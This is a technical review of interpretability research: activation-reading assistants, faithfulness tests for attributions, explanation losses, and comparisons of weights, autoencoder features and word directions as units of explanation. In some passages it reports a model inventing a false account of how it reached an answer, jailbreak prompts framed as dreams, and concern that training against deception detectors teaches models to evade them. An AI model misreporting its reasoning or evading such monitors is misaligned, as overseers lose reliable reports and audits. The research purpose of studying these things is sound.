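W_enc and b give each of 32,768 concepts a score, TopK sets all but the 16 highest to zero, and W_emb turns those 16 back into a vector for the decoder. The decoder is a copy of the generator, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, with a small set of trainable weights added. The encoder doesn't receive the question, so its concepts can't be tailored to a particular answer.

Training starts with ordinary web text cut into three consecutive pieces of 16 tokens. The generator reads the first two, the encoder processes its hidden states for the second, and the decoder must predict the third. This stage needs no labelled explanations. Huang and colleagues then freeze the encoder and train the decoder to answer questions about what the generator assumes about a user, such as the user's employment. An extra loss reactivates concepts that have stopped appearing; without it, nearly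 a third became inactive.

One test gave the generator a "top-secret shortcut" containing the answer to a hard question about prime numbers. When asked whether it had used a shortcut, the generator usually invented a clever mathematical method. The assistant revealed the shortcut much more often. However, the assistant read hidden states from the message that contained the shortcut, and the generator needed the shortcut to answer. The test therefore can't show whether the assistant detected that the generator used the shortcut or only that the shortcut was present.

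In another test, prompts tricked the generator into giving dangerous instructions. When the prompt disguised the request as a dream, the assistant identified the harmful action in 50% of cases, while every other method scored below 30%. On a more complicated trick, removing the 16-concept limit more than tripled the assistant's success rate. The limit makes an answer easier to check, because a reader can inspect the few concepts behind it, but it can discard information needed for a correct answer.

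An assistant that can list those concepts may still give an answer that is unfaithful to the generator. When the generator refused harmful requests, it typically cited the user's safety, but the assistant mentioned legal liability about half the time. Huang and colleagues point out that a concept associated with legal contexts was among the most active in 48 of 50 cases. But that concept's description also includes full stops and references to future events, so its activity is weak evidence that law was involved, and even weaker evidence that law was the reason for the refusal.

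The arithmetic example is more convincing. The generator sometimes ranks 9.11 above 9.9, and dates came up in about 30% of the assistant's answers about such comparisons. Earlier researchers had suppressed neurons related to dates in a Llama model, which corrected the error. That experiment supports the explanation because it changed the generator's computation.

Other tools that read hidden states have had little success identifying causes without such interventions. Karvonen and colleagues gave an AI agent access to sparse autoencoders and two kinds of trained model that describe activations in words. None of the three improved the agent's predictions of how prompt edits would change a model's behaviour, compared with reading the transcript alone. The tools' output usually mentioned both the relevant part of the prompt and the behaviour. But when an edit did change the behaviour, one tool's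 output identified that part of the prompt as the cause in only 0.6% of cases.

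## Whether attributions become more faithful

An explanation of an output implies a prediction about how changing the input would change that output. If a model wrote "goal" because of the word "football", hiding "football" should make "goal" less likely. Most tests of faithfulness check such predictions, but differ in what they remove and what they measure.

### Sufficiency, comprehensiveness and agreement

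DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, a collection of seven text datasets in which people had marked the evidence for each answer, test faithfulness by comprehensiveness and sufficiency, the two properties that IvRA's losses reward. They calculate comprehensiveness as the fall in the probability of the model's prediction ŷ when they remove the highlighted words r from the text x:

comprehensiveness = p(ŷ | x) − p(ŷ | x∖r)

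The sufficiency test gives the model only the highlighted words. Suppose a model assigns a film review a 0.90 probability of being negative. The probability falls to 0.30 without "dull" and "waste", and is 0.85 with only those two words. Comprehensiveness is 0.60 (0.90 − 0.30), and the two words are nearly sufficient. An explanation can pass one test and fail the other. For example, if a review makes the same complaint five times, one instance may be sufficient, but removing it changes the probability little.

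DeYoung and colleagues score agreement with human-marked words separately from faithfulness, because this agreement measures plausibility. They say the best way to measure faithfulness is an open question.

Neither test checks the size of each token's score. Agreement, one of Guide Labs' five conditions, compares the score with the change in the logit when the token is masked. Suppose an attribution gives a token a score of 2.0 logits, but masking it lowers the logit by only 1.1. The error is 0.9, so the attribution fails if the tolerance ξ is 0.5 and passes if it is 1. Comprehensiveness would miss this error because removing the token did lower the model's confidence. But if another token scores 1.5 and masking it lowers the logit by that amount, a reader comparing scores would wrongly conclude that the first token is more important.

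A score computed by masking a token always agrees with the effect of masking that token, so an informative test must use a different intervention, such as masking two tokens together when they repeat the same information.

### Why missing words mislead an ordinary model

These tests work only if the model treats a hidden word as missing information. Madsen, Reddy and Chandar (2023), in *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models*, point out that models such as RoBERTa usually see only 12% or 15% of tokens masked in their original training, whereas a removal test may hide anything up to the whole text. Fine-tuning on complete texts can also make a model forget what the mask symbol means. (Madsen is also an author of the Guide Labs paper.)

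When every word was masked, a RoBERTa model fine-tuned in the ordinary way did worse than always choosing the most common class. Only the length of the text remained, so the model should have done at least as well as that baseline. Its lower score means the masks were pushing it towards other answers.

Such a bias can distort a whole set of importance scores. If a model tends to treat masks as negative, hiding almost any word in a positive review will lower the probability of "positive". Almost every word will then look important, regardless of which words the model relied on to classify the complete review.

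An earlier remedy was to mask the supposedly important words throughout the dataset, retrain the model and measure how much accuracy it lost. This trains the model on masked inputs, but it takes a lot of compute and tests a different model from the one that needs explaining. The choice of which words to mask may also leak information about the label.

### Fine-tuning on masked text

Madsen and colleagues instead fine-tune the model once, on both complete and masked texts. They leave half of each training batch intact. For each text in the other half, they pick a masking rate between 0% and 100%, with all rates equally likely, and mask that share of the tokens at random. They use the ordinary classification loss.

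The experiments covered two sizes of RoBERTa, with 125 million and 355 million parameters, on 16 classification datasets, with no reported loss of accuracy on complete texts. Training on masked texts alone did lower accuracy, so the half of the training texts left unmasked matters. The method needed up to about twice as many passes through the data. The larger model sometimes failed to train properly on two sets of questions about artificial stories, in up to three runs out of five.

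An explanation determines which words are hidden, so the masked text could still be out of distribution for a model trained on random masks. Madsen and colleagues checked for this by comparing the model's internal activations on text masked at random and text masked according to an explanation. After masked fine-tuning, the test rarely found a difference, and the main exceptions were a few datasets with every word hidden. Models given ordinary fine-tuning often failed the test. Madsen and colleagues acknowledge that passing it doesn't prove that a model handles the masks sensibly.

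The test for an importance measure masks the top-ranked words (10% of the text, for example), recalculates the importance of the remaining words, masks the next group and continues until nothing is left. If the measure is faithful, the model's accuracy should fall faster than when words are masked at random. The score is the area between the two accuracy curves, as a percentage of the area for an ideal ranking that removes all useful information in the first step, so a score of zero means the measure is no better than random.

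The table gives scores for the smaller model, using measures that ignore whether a word counts for or against the prediction. The retraining columns come from an earlier study. Integrated gradients, in the third row, averages the gradient over a series of inputs between a blank baseline and the real text.

| Importance measure | Film reviews, masked fine-tuning | Film reviews, retraining | Story questions, masked fine-tuning | Story questions, retraining |
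|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 40.4% | 26.1% | 96.3% | 57.8% |
| Input times gradient | 23.5% | 18.6% | 92.0% | 48.1% |
| Integrated gradients | 45.3% | 32.9% | 98.3% | 42.0% |
| Masking one word at a time | 54.9% | – | 96.3% | – |

Scores rise above 100% when a measure distinguishes words that support the prediction from words that oppose it. Masking "moving" in "slow but moving" leaves a text that looks negative, which can hurt accuracy more than masking everything. On film reviews, masking one word at a time scored 171% in this version, and a beam search for the most damaging order in which to mask the words scored 187%.

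Madsen and colleagues conclude that measures based on masking are consistently the most faithful. The results on film reviews support this, but on the story questions integrated gradients did about as well as masking one word at a time. These measures also have an advantage because the test itself masks words.

It is harder to show that the training made attributions more faithful. Madsen and colleagues did not score the same measures on ordinarily fine-tuned models, because masks distort those models' predictions and would make the scores meaningless. The comparison with retraining is also imperfect, because it uses different models and a flawed test. The experiments do show that a simple change to fine-tuning makes the removal test usable with little loss of accuracy, at least for classifiers. Madsen and colleagues suggest that training with random masks in the input could also teach text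 generators to handle masks, but leave this to future work.

### Steerling-8B's mask-token baseline

Steerling-8B is a masked diffusion model, so it sees masked text throughout its training. During instruction training, Guide Labs masked tokens in the prompt as well as in the answer, whereas LLaDA, the diffusion model whose recipe it adapted, masks only the answer. Masking the prompt matters because users usually want to know which words of their prompt influenced the answer.

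To score those words, Madsen and colleagues at Guide Labs use integrated gradients, with the mask token's vector as the baseline. Let T_i be the vector for token i and T_mask the vector for the mask. The score for an output token y is

φ_i = (1/S) Σ_s (T_i − T_mask) · ∇ℓ_y(T^(s))

where T^(s) = T_mask + (s/S)(T_i − T_mask) is one of S points on the straight line from the mask to the token, and ∇ℓ_y is the gradient of the logit at that point. Averaging along the line avoids the error that a single gradient makes when a logit levels off. In the earlier example of min(x, 1) at x = 3, the slope is 1 for the first third of the path from 0 and zero after that. The average slope is 1/3, and multiplying by the distance of 3 gives 1, which is exactly how much the logit falls when x becomes 0.

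With several tokens, the result depends on how the other tokens change, which the one-token formula doesn't specify. Integrated gradients usually moves all tokens from the baseline together. The scores then add up to the effect of masking every token, but a single score need not match the effect of masking that token alone. Suppose "not" and "good" add 2 to the logit for "negative", but only when both are present. Integrated gradients gives each word a score of 1. Masking either word alone lowers the logit by 2, so each score has an agreement error of 1.

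The argument for validity also has a gap. Guide Labs describes the line from mask to token as a path of states on which the model was trained. But during training the model receives either the mask's vector or a real token's vector, never one halfway between them. A trained baseline is better than a vector of zeros, but it doesn't guarantee sensible gradients along the whole path.

Guide Labs argues from the model's design that these input attributions are faithful. Its four interpretability metrics all concern the concept layer, so none of them tests the attributions. The RoBERTa results can't replace such a test, because their integrated gradients started from a vector of zeros. A direct test on Steerling-8B would mask individual tokens and small groups of tokens, then compare the changes in the logit with the attribution scores. Users could also rely on masking alone, but it needs one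 run of the model per token, whereas integrated gradients can score every token in a prompt from a few dozen gradient calculations (the RoBERTa study used 20).

### When random maps work as well as human ones

Masked training prepares a model for the test without specifying which words should matter. Other methods do specify this, by adding a loss that compares the model's importance scores with evidence that people marked. In *A negative case analysis of visual grounding methods for VQA*, Shrestha, Kafle and Kanan (2020) tested whether accuracy gains from such methods show that a model has learned to use the right evidence. The models they tested answer questions about photographs and are predictive, not generative.

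Such a model can often answer without using the picture. If "tennis" is the usual answer to "What sport is this?" in the training data, the model can learn to answer "tennis" every time. The dataset in this study, VQA-CPv2, exposes this shortcut because its test questions have a different mix of answers from its training questions.

Two methods, HINT and SCR, try to make the model use the image when it answers. Both use gradients to measure how sensitive the answer is to each image region. HINT penalises the model when its ranking of regions differs from the ranking in a human attention map. SCR penalises it when the correct answer is more sensitive to unimportant regions than to important ones, which SCR identifies from people's written explanations.

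Shrestha and colleagues replaced the human evidence with deliberately bad targets. One version reversed the importance scores, which trained the model to focus on irrelevant regions. Two others used random scores, one keeping them fixed and the other redrawing them on each pass through the data. The baseline model, trained without an importance loss, answered 40.1% of the test questions correctly.

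| Target for the importance loss | Accuracy with HINT | Accuracy with SCR |
|---|---|---|
| Human evidence | 48.2% | 49.1% |
| Reversed human evidence | 48.0% | 49.2% |
| Fixed random scores | 48.1% | 49.1% |
| New random scores on each pass | 48.1% | 49.2% |

The differences between targets were not statistically significant. Models trained on good targets and those trained on bad ones also tended to succeed and fail on the same questions, with about 90% overlap.

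Shrestha and colleagues attribute the gains to regularisation, meaning that the extra loss stops the model from fitting its training data too closely. Accuracy on the training questions fell from 84.0% to about 75% with human evidence, which suggests that the model was forgetting the usual answers. On a related dataset where the usual answers stay the same, forgetting them should lower accuracy, and accuracy on new questions did fall from 64.4% to 61.3%. They also tested a loss that used no importance maps and pushed the score of every answer, right or wrong, towards zero. Applying this loss to a fixed 1% of the training data was enough to reach 48.9%.

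Models trained on human evidence more often relied on a relevant region when they answered correctly, but they did so in only 30% of correct answers with HINT and 20% with SCR.

An explanation loss can therefore improve a model for reasons unrelated to the content of the explanations. The same could be true of generators. TokenCompose's attention losses produced better images than ordinary fine-tuning on the same photographs, but a more revealing control would use masks from the wrong photographs. If most of the improvement remained, matching words to objects would explain little of it.

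Random maps do not always do as well as human ones. Quintin, in a roundup of research on training with explanations for the AI Alignment Forum, discusses *VisFIS*, a later study of visual question answering. *VisFIS* combined a loss for matching human maps with three others, which trained the model to answer correctly from the important regions alone, to be uncertain without them and to ignore changes elsewhere. This improved accuracy on both familiar and unfamiliar kinds of data. Predictions were more accurate when explanations were both plausible and faithful, but not when they were only plausible. If the gradient scores in the earlier experiments did not reflect what the model was using, that would explain why human maps added so little.

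### How much weight to give an explanation loss

The weight on the loss matters as well as its target. Faruqui and Dubey (2026), in *Explanation-Aware Learning for Enhanced Interpretability in Biomedical Imaging*, trained 224 classifiers to detect one of seven conditions in chest X-rays. These are also predictive models. Each produces a heat map from gradients in its last convolutional layer, and radiologists had drawn boxes around the diseased areas. The added loss was

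L_exp = 1 − (share of the hottest half of the map that lies inside the boxes)

with a weight α of 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 or 1. If 40% of the hottest half lies inside the boxes, the loss is 0.6.

Median accuracy stayed roughly constant as the weight increased, but the mean fell slightly and the results became more variable, so strong supervision harmed some models and left most unaffected. A larger share of the maps' total heat fell inside the boxes, but the maps did worse on two other measures. They touched fewer boxes, and a smaller share of their hottest half lay inside the boxes.

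The last result is odd because the loss directly rewards the share of the hottest half that falls inside the boxes. Faruqui and Dubey say that weaker supervision gives broader maps, whose hottest areas are more likely to overlap with large boxes. That doesn't explain why giving the loss more weight lowers this share. A designer therefore can't assume that increasing the weight will improve even the score used in the loss.

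Faruqui and Dubey call these measures "spatial faithfulness", but they all compare the map with the radiologists' boxes, so in the terms used here they measure plausibility. Testing faithfulness would require hiding the highlighted area and checking whether the diagnosis changes.

### Training for the score instead of the explanation

More generally, a model can learn to score well on an explanation test without becoming easier to understand. For example, a classifier trained for comprehensiveness could use one conspicuous word to set its confidence. It would still decide between "positive" and "negative" from the whole review, but give its answer a probability of 0.95 when the word is visible and 0.55 when it is hidden. Highlighting that word would earn a comprehensiveness score of 0.40 but wouldn't explain why the classifier called a review negative. Agreement wouldn't reveal the problem,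 because hiding the word does have the predicted effect. DeYoung and colleagues cite work by Pruthi and colleagues that shows how easily training can make attention weights deceptive.

Quintin nevertheless came to favour training models to fit their explanations, because ordinary training is unlikely to produce the most interpretable model possible. Developers can also train for properties that any good importance map must have. For example, disturbing the regions a map marks as unimportant should affect the output less than disturbing those it marks as important. Quintin accepts that this doesn't make the map correct, but argues that it rules out many maps that are definitely wrong.

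One reply to the objection is to make the explanation part of the computation. In some text classifiers, one network selects words and a second makes the prediction from those words alone. But the first network can still encode the answer in its choice of words, a problem that Madsen and colleagues described in 2024 for jointly trained explainers and predictors.

The other reply is to keep the test separate from the training. Masked fine-tuning comes close because it teaches the model to handle random masks without rewarding any particular explanation, so Madsen and colleagues could compare nine importance measures on the same model. IvRA, by contrast, trained on almost the same quantities that it reported. Beam search also makes the test less independent. It doesn't change the model, but it searches for the ranking with the best score, so a high score partly reflects the search, much as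 Drori's pruning could find a circuit for a nonsense task. A suitable independent test would replace words with other words instead of masks. Researchers would also have to ask people to predict the model's answers to new inputs to find out whether it has become easier to understand.

Quintin proposes an experiment that measures how easily a model can evade an explanation method. Researchers label every feature that could help with a task, then penalise the model for relying on those features according to the method. They increase the penalty until the method shows almost no reliance on them. If the method is sound, accuracy should fall sharply, because nothing else in the input is useful. If accuracy stays high, the model has learned to use the features in a way the method can't detect.

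In 2025 and 2026, safety researchers debated the same problem for tools that read a model's internal states, such as detectors for deception. Critics of using these tools in training fear that a model penalised whenever a detector fires may learn to represent deception differently instead of becoming honest. Developers could then no longer use the detector to audit the model. Supporters reply that training on outputs alone also rewards a model that behaves well for bad reasons, and that internal signals might help to identify such a model. They would keep some detectors out of training to check the result. Even those detectors become less independent if developers repeatedly discard models that trigger them, since this also selects for deception that the detectors miss.

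## Which internal representations are easiest to interpret

To explain a model's internals, a researcher must first choose a unit to interpret, such as a neuron, a single weight, a direction in the hidden state, a sparse autoencoder feature, a named concept or a piece of readable text. If a neuron is said to detect digits, for example, someone who knows this description should be able to predict which new texts activate it. Switching the neuron off should harm the model's predictions about numbers and little else. A second training run should produce a similar neuron, and units of this kind should together account for much of the model's output.

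Few studies apply all four tests to the same unit, so any comparison has to combine evidence from different models.

### Single weights

A single weight is the smallest unit one could try to describe, since a neuron's activity combines the effects of many weights. In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) studied when a single weight matters across a model's ordinary text, not just within one task. They set the weight to zero and measured how much the next-token probabilities changed at each position. They then gave the passages with the largest changes to Gemini 3 Flash, a language model, which generated 100 short Python functions meant to pick out such positions. For example, one function returns true when the current token is "import" or "from".

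Each function f faces two checks. Let CE₀ be the loss of the intact model and ΔCE the rise in loss when the weight is missing everywhere. CE_f is the loss when the weight works only where f is true, and CE_¬f the loss when it works only where f is false. Then

recovery = 1 − (CE_f − CE₀)/ΔCE

inverse = 1 − (CE_¬f − CE₀)/ΔCE

A good function picks positions that contain the weight's whole effect, so its recovery is near 1 and its inverse is near 0. Suppose removing a weight raises the loss from 2.000 to 2.010. If restoring it only at "import" and "from" lowers the loss to 2.001, recovery is 0.9. If restoring it everywhere else lowers the loss only to 2.008, the inverse is 0.2.

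The score is the smaller of recovery and 1 − inverse, which is 0.8 here, and a weight passes if it scores at least 0.75. The function can be true for at most half of all positions, because a function that is always true would get a perfect score without explaining anything. A function that picks half the positions at random should score about 0.5.

The best function for each weight must then also work on new text. For the "robust" rate, the function's average score over ten unseen samples must reliably exceed the threshold. The table shows the share of sampled nonzero MLP weights that passed.

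| Model | Training text | Same text | New text | Robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's sparse model | Python code | 37.3% | 35.3% | 15.0% |
| Drori's sparse model | simple stories | 21.4% | 17.2% | 9.6% |
| Drori's dense model | simple stories | 13.2% | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m (dense) | general text | 12.0% | 5.0% | 0.4% |

The paper's abstract gives a range of 12 to 31% for sparse models, which matches none of these columns. Drori's two models offer the fairest comparison because they share an architecture and training set. OpenAI's model may have an advantage because programming keywords are easy to describe.

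In the sparse models, about a quarter of the weights with the largest effects passed the robust test. Dense models have few weights with such large effects, probably because they spread each function over many weights. Removing one then changes almost nothing, which leaves little to describe. This makes dense models hard to interpret weight by weight, but their weights may still follow rules.

A neuron's individual weights can also show details that a label for the whole neuron omits. One neuron in Drori's sparse model is active on verbs of speech such as "said" and "whispered". Its weights show that "thought" and "believed" reduce its activation, as do commas and full stops.

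The rates depend heavily on the method. For one weight involved in closing quotation marks, the best function limited to the current token scored −0.98, while one that could also use up to eight previous tokens scored 0.83. Replacing Gemini with another language model changed the rates by up to 30 percentage points, although the order of the four models stayed the same. The functions describe when a weight matters but not what it computes.

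Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim conclude that the great majority of parameters in sparse models have an explanation, but this is true only because they count the zeros, which make up 98–99% of the parameters. At least 85% of the nonzero weights failed the robust test. The study also doesn't test whether the same roles appear in a second training run.

### Sparse autoencoder features and random baselines

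Each feature of a sparse autoencoder has a learned encoder part, which determines when the feature is active, and a learned decoder direction, which the feature adds to the reconstructed hidden state.

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) asked how much of a feature's apparent quality depends on learning both the encoder and the decoder. They trained autoencoders on the language model Gemma-2-2B with one of the two frozen at random values. In a third, "soft-frozen" version, each decoder direction could move but had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting direction.

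| Test | Fully trained | Soft-frozen decoder | Frozen decoder | Frozen encoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Variance explained | 0.85 | 0.79 | 0.58 | 0.60 |
| Accuracy of descriptions | 0.90 | 0.88 | – | – |
| Detecting a concept with one feature | 0.70 | – | 0.70 | 0.65 |
| Editing one fact without changing others | 0.72–0.74 | up to 0.78 | 0.57–0.62 | 0.63 |

The first row covers a different type of autoencoder from the other three rows. In the editing test, the experimenters might copy feature values from "Tokyo" to "Paris" so that the model places Paris in Japan but still gives French as its language.

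The soft-frozen version comes closest to the trained one overall, but it is far from random. A direction with a cosine of 0.8 to its start can have a cosine of 0.6 to any direction at right angles to that start. Nearly all directions in Gemma's 2,304-dimensional hidden state are close to right angles with each other, so training could turn every feature substantially towards a meaningful direction. The frozen decoder's tie at detecting concepts is also weaker evidence than it looks, because the test uses the features' activations, which come from the encoder, and the encoder was still learning.

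The results still cast doubt on the tests, since a description accuracy of 0.88 evidently doesn't require freely learned directions. Korznikov and colleagues also built artificial hidden states from 3,200 known features, some common and some rare. Four types of autoencoder each explained about 71% of the variance, but three recovered only 7–9% of the features and the fourth recovered 43%. The researchers present their work as a critique of evaluation methods, not a rejection of sparse autoencoders.

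*Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) randomised the language model instead of the autoencoder. Features from transformers with random weights and from trained transformers often received similar description scores. One likely reason is that even a random network gives each word a distinctive hidden state, so a feature can respond to a single word and be easy to describe without reflecting anything the model learned.

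Researchers who use sparse autoencoders mostly accept the finding but attribute it partly to the scoring. A forum comment, *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE*, reports second-hand that Adam Karvonen, Sam Marks and others consider the finding valid but partly a product of the automatic description process. Paulo and Belrose (2026) similarly object in *Evaluating SAE Interpretability Without Explanations* that description scores mix the quality of the description with the clarity of the feature. Better tests seem possible. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (2026) compared features with concepts that people had marked in images. Some scores clearly separated trained autoencoders from untrained ones and from random activations, although others barely did.

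### Features that change with the random seed

Two autoencoders trained on the same hidden states from different random seeds can learn different features. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev et al., 2026) measured this with 96 autoencoders for one layer of GPT-2. A feature counted as reappearing in another run if that run's autoencoder had a direction with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 to it. On average, a feature reappeared in about 75% of the other runs, but most features reappeared in nearly all of them or almost none.

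Removing the stable features damaged both the reconstruction and GPT-2's next-token predictions far more than removing four times as many unstable ones, a ratio chosen because unstable features are active less often. The unstable features also tended to respond to superficial patterns. The word "substring" appeared in 38.9% of their descriptions, against 11.3% for stable features.

Unstable features together cover much the same region of the hidden state in every run, so they aren't simply noise. For example, one run might find three features along the axes of a three-dimensional space, while another finds a feature along (1, 1, 1). That feature's cosine with each axis is 0.58, so it counts as new, even though the first run's features can represent it exactly. Similarly, unlabelled data can't determine the axes of a latent code.

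As a practical remedy, Gerasimov and colleagues pooled features from several runs, removed duplicates and used the ones that recurred most to initialise a new autoencoder. After brief further training, it reconstructed hidden states about as well as an ordinary autoencoder.

This is a good answer to the complaint that features depend on the autoencoder's seed. But all 96 autoencoders were trained on activations from the same copy of GPT-2, so the experiment doesn't show whether a second GPT-2, trained from scratch, would contain the same features, which is what the recurrence test checks in a model trained to be explainable.

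### Directions that correspond to words

Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, started from words instead of searching for features and naming them later. Their Jacobian lens uses the average

J_l = E[∂h_final / ∂h_l]

over a thousand texts. It measures how a small change to the hidden state at layer l affects the final hidden state at the same position and later ones. Combining J_l with the output layer gives one direction for each token in the vocabulary, the direction that on average makes the model more likely to produce that token now or later. Reading a hidden state through the lens gives a ranked list of words.

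For example, the researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic's model, to complete "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". The word "spider" ranked highly in the middle layers, although it appeared in neither the prompt nor the answer. When they swapped the "spider" direction for the "ant" direction, the answer changed from 8 to 6. Across 50 questions with a hidden step, swaps produced the intended answer 70% of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and 54% in the smaller Haiku 4.5.

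Swaps were less reliable when the same replacement had to work for many questions. For instance, replacing "France" with "China" should change the capital, the language and the continent. The intended answer ranked first in 76 of 192 trials, and in 101 when the swap was twice as strong. Most failures involved concepts that were only weakly present in the lens before the swap, especially number words.

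The lens selects directions for their effect on words, so they should have some effect on the model's answers. To test whether other directions could do the same, Gurnee and colleagues obtained a vector for each concept by a different method and split it into two parts. The part that a few word directions could reproduce held only 6–7% of the vector's variance. Yet when the model was prompted to think of an item, such as a sport, and name it, swapping this part put the new item among the top five answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% when swapping the rest.

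Word directions cover little of the model's ordinary work and account for at most 10% of the variance in any layer. When the researchers swapped "Spanish" for "French" while the model read a Spanish passage, it reported that the passage was French and named Victor Hugo as an author in that language. Asked to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish. According to Anthropic, a model that couldn't use these directions still conversed normally but lost its more complex abilities.

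The lens is a post hoc tool, but the researchers also used the idea in training. They trained a model to state ethical principles when interrupted and asked to reflect. The model then behaved better even when nobody interrupted it, and words such as "honest" appeared in the lens. Removing the directions for those words undid most of the improvement, so training what the model says had changed the computation behind its behaviour. Such training can therefore also change what the lens shows, which could make the lens less useful as an independent check.

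The method handles only concepts that fit in one token, and its output is mostly unreadable in the first third of the layers. Anthropic ran the main experiments on its own models. It also invited outside comment, published as *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026). In that collection, Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind replicates some of the findings on an openly available model. Dehaene and Naccache point out that the roughly 25 words active at once often overlap, and that later analyses put the number of distinct ideas closer to six.

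### Readable intermediate states

Another option is to build a model that has to pass through readable states before producing its output. Yang (2026), in *Generative Interpretability via Scalable Neuro-Symbolic Models*, calls these states checkpoints and requires that people can understand them without a separate tool and that the rest of the computation depends on them.

In Yang's example, a customer-service system uses a neural network to interpret a complaint, but the refund amount appears as an explicit value that a rule or a person can check before the system pays. Neuro-symbolic models, which combine neural networks with symbols and rules, can work this way. One existing system, NLProlog, answers questions through a chain of explicit proof steps and uses a neural network only to judge how similar two phrases are.

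Yang argues that several checkpoints are necessary because a single concept layer shows only one moment in a long computation. Written reasoning isn't enough either, since it can be unfaithful. Yang also opposes giving every direction in a model a single meaning. A d-dimensional space can hold exponentially many nearly perpendicular directions, which superposition uses to represent concepts. If each dimension had one meaning, the number of concepts could grow only in proportion to d. Checkpoints would leave the rest of the network free to use superposition.

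The paper has no experiments, so it is still unknown how much such checkpoints would reduce generation quality. Yang names three unsolved problems: building a symbol system broad enough for a general language model, connecting it to the network without restricting it to one task, and deciding which knowledge belongs in rules. Cyc, a project that began writing down general knowledge by hand in the 1980s, shows how hard the first problem is.

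Yang also overstates the case against post hoc tools by claiming that they recover readable states only after the model has produced its output. Someone who has already computed the Jacobian lens can read and change a hidden state before the next token appears. Checkpoints could also have a leakage problem. If several refund amounts are acceptable, the network's choice among them could carry information that isn't in the label "refund".

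### The units compared

In the table, "unknown" means that none of the studies discussed here measured the property.

| Unit | Predicting activity | Effect of a change | Recurrence | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons | good if few are active at once, poor in dense models | as expected in a few small circuits | unknown | all of an MLP's output, none of attention |
| Single weights | robust for 10–15% in sparse models | tested only by removal | unknown | most nonzero weights unexplained |
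| Word directions | the method supplies the name | strong for reasoning, weak for fluent writing | similar in three Claude models, seeds untested | at most 10% of variance |
| Autoencoder features | good, but so are some baselines | good, but so are some baselines | 75% across autoencoders for one model | about 85% of variance in one test |
| Named concepts | labels help, but leakage remains | reliable in proteins, mixed elsewhere | same names by design, same roles unknown | named share often unclear |
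| Readable text and symbols | anyone can read them | unreliable for text, untested for symbols | unknown | only the steps that appear |

No unit does well on every criterion. Word directions have the best causal evidence for hidden steps in reasoning, while named concepts suit someone who knows in advance what to look for. Neurons in a model where only a few are active at once look more promising for a complete account of one layer, because the layer's output consists entirely of their contributions.

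### Why the scores cannot be ranked

The figures of 90% for autoencoder features, 87% for neurons in the sparse transformer and 15% for weights are not directly comparable. The first two are average accuracies on a task where guessing scores 50%, and they come from different models and different text. The third is the share of weights that passed a strict threshold. Accuracy also depends on the comparison examples. The explanation "sport" is enough to tell a football report from random text, even if the feature responds only to goalkeepers.

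Measures of coverage and recurrence have the same problem. Word directions account for little of a concept's variance but most of its influence on reports, so variance can be a poor measure of importance. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (2026) counts a feature as shared between two runs only if its encoder and decoder both match those of the same feature in the other run, which is a stricter rule than the one used to get the 75% figure.

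Rankings can be unreliable even within one benchmark. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) repeated the tests in SAEBench, the standard collection, on one unchanged autoencoder. On the test of detecting a concept with a single feature, two single-run scores had to differ by about 0.035 for the difference to be reliable. The headline gap on this kind of test in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* is smaller, with 0.72 for trained autoencoders and 0.69 for baselines. Chanin also found that another score got worse the longer an autoencoder trained, and that different tests' rankings of similar autoencoders were almost unrelated, with an average correlation of 0.08.

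### A fairer comparison

A fair experiment would train an ordinary model, a weight-sparse model, a model with few active neurons and a model with a concept layer on the same text, each from several random seeds. It is difficult to hold both compute and generation quality fixed, because a weight-sparse model needs far more compute to reach the same loss. The experimenters could set a compute budget and use the loss that the weakest design reaches within it as the target for every model. They would make the other models small enough to reach only that loss, and use the saved compute for post hoc tools such as sparse autoencoders. Each approach would then have the same total compute budget, including the compute needed for its explanations. Blind ratings of generated text would check whether equal loss meant equal quality.

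The researchers would choose units at random, favouring those that affect the output more, so that thousands of unimportant weights couldn't dominate the result. People and a language model would read each unit's description and predict where it is active in new text, including near misses such as basketball for a "football" unit. They would also predict how changing the unit alters particular logits. To test whether units recur across separately trained models, the researchers would match them by when they are active rather than by direction, since the same direction can mean different things in two models. To test how much the descriptions cover, they would remove all the described units together and measure how much of the prediction disappears.

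Every test would need a version with random units and another with shuffled descriptions, to show how high a score can be when there is nothing to explain.
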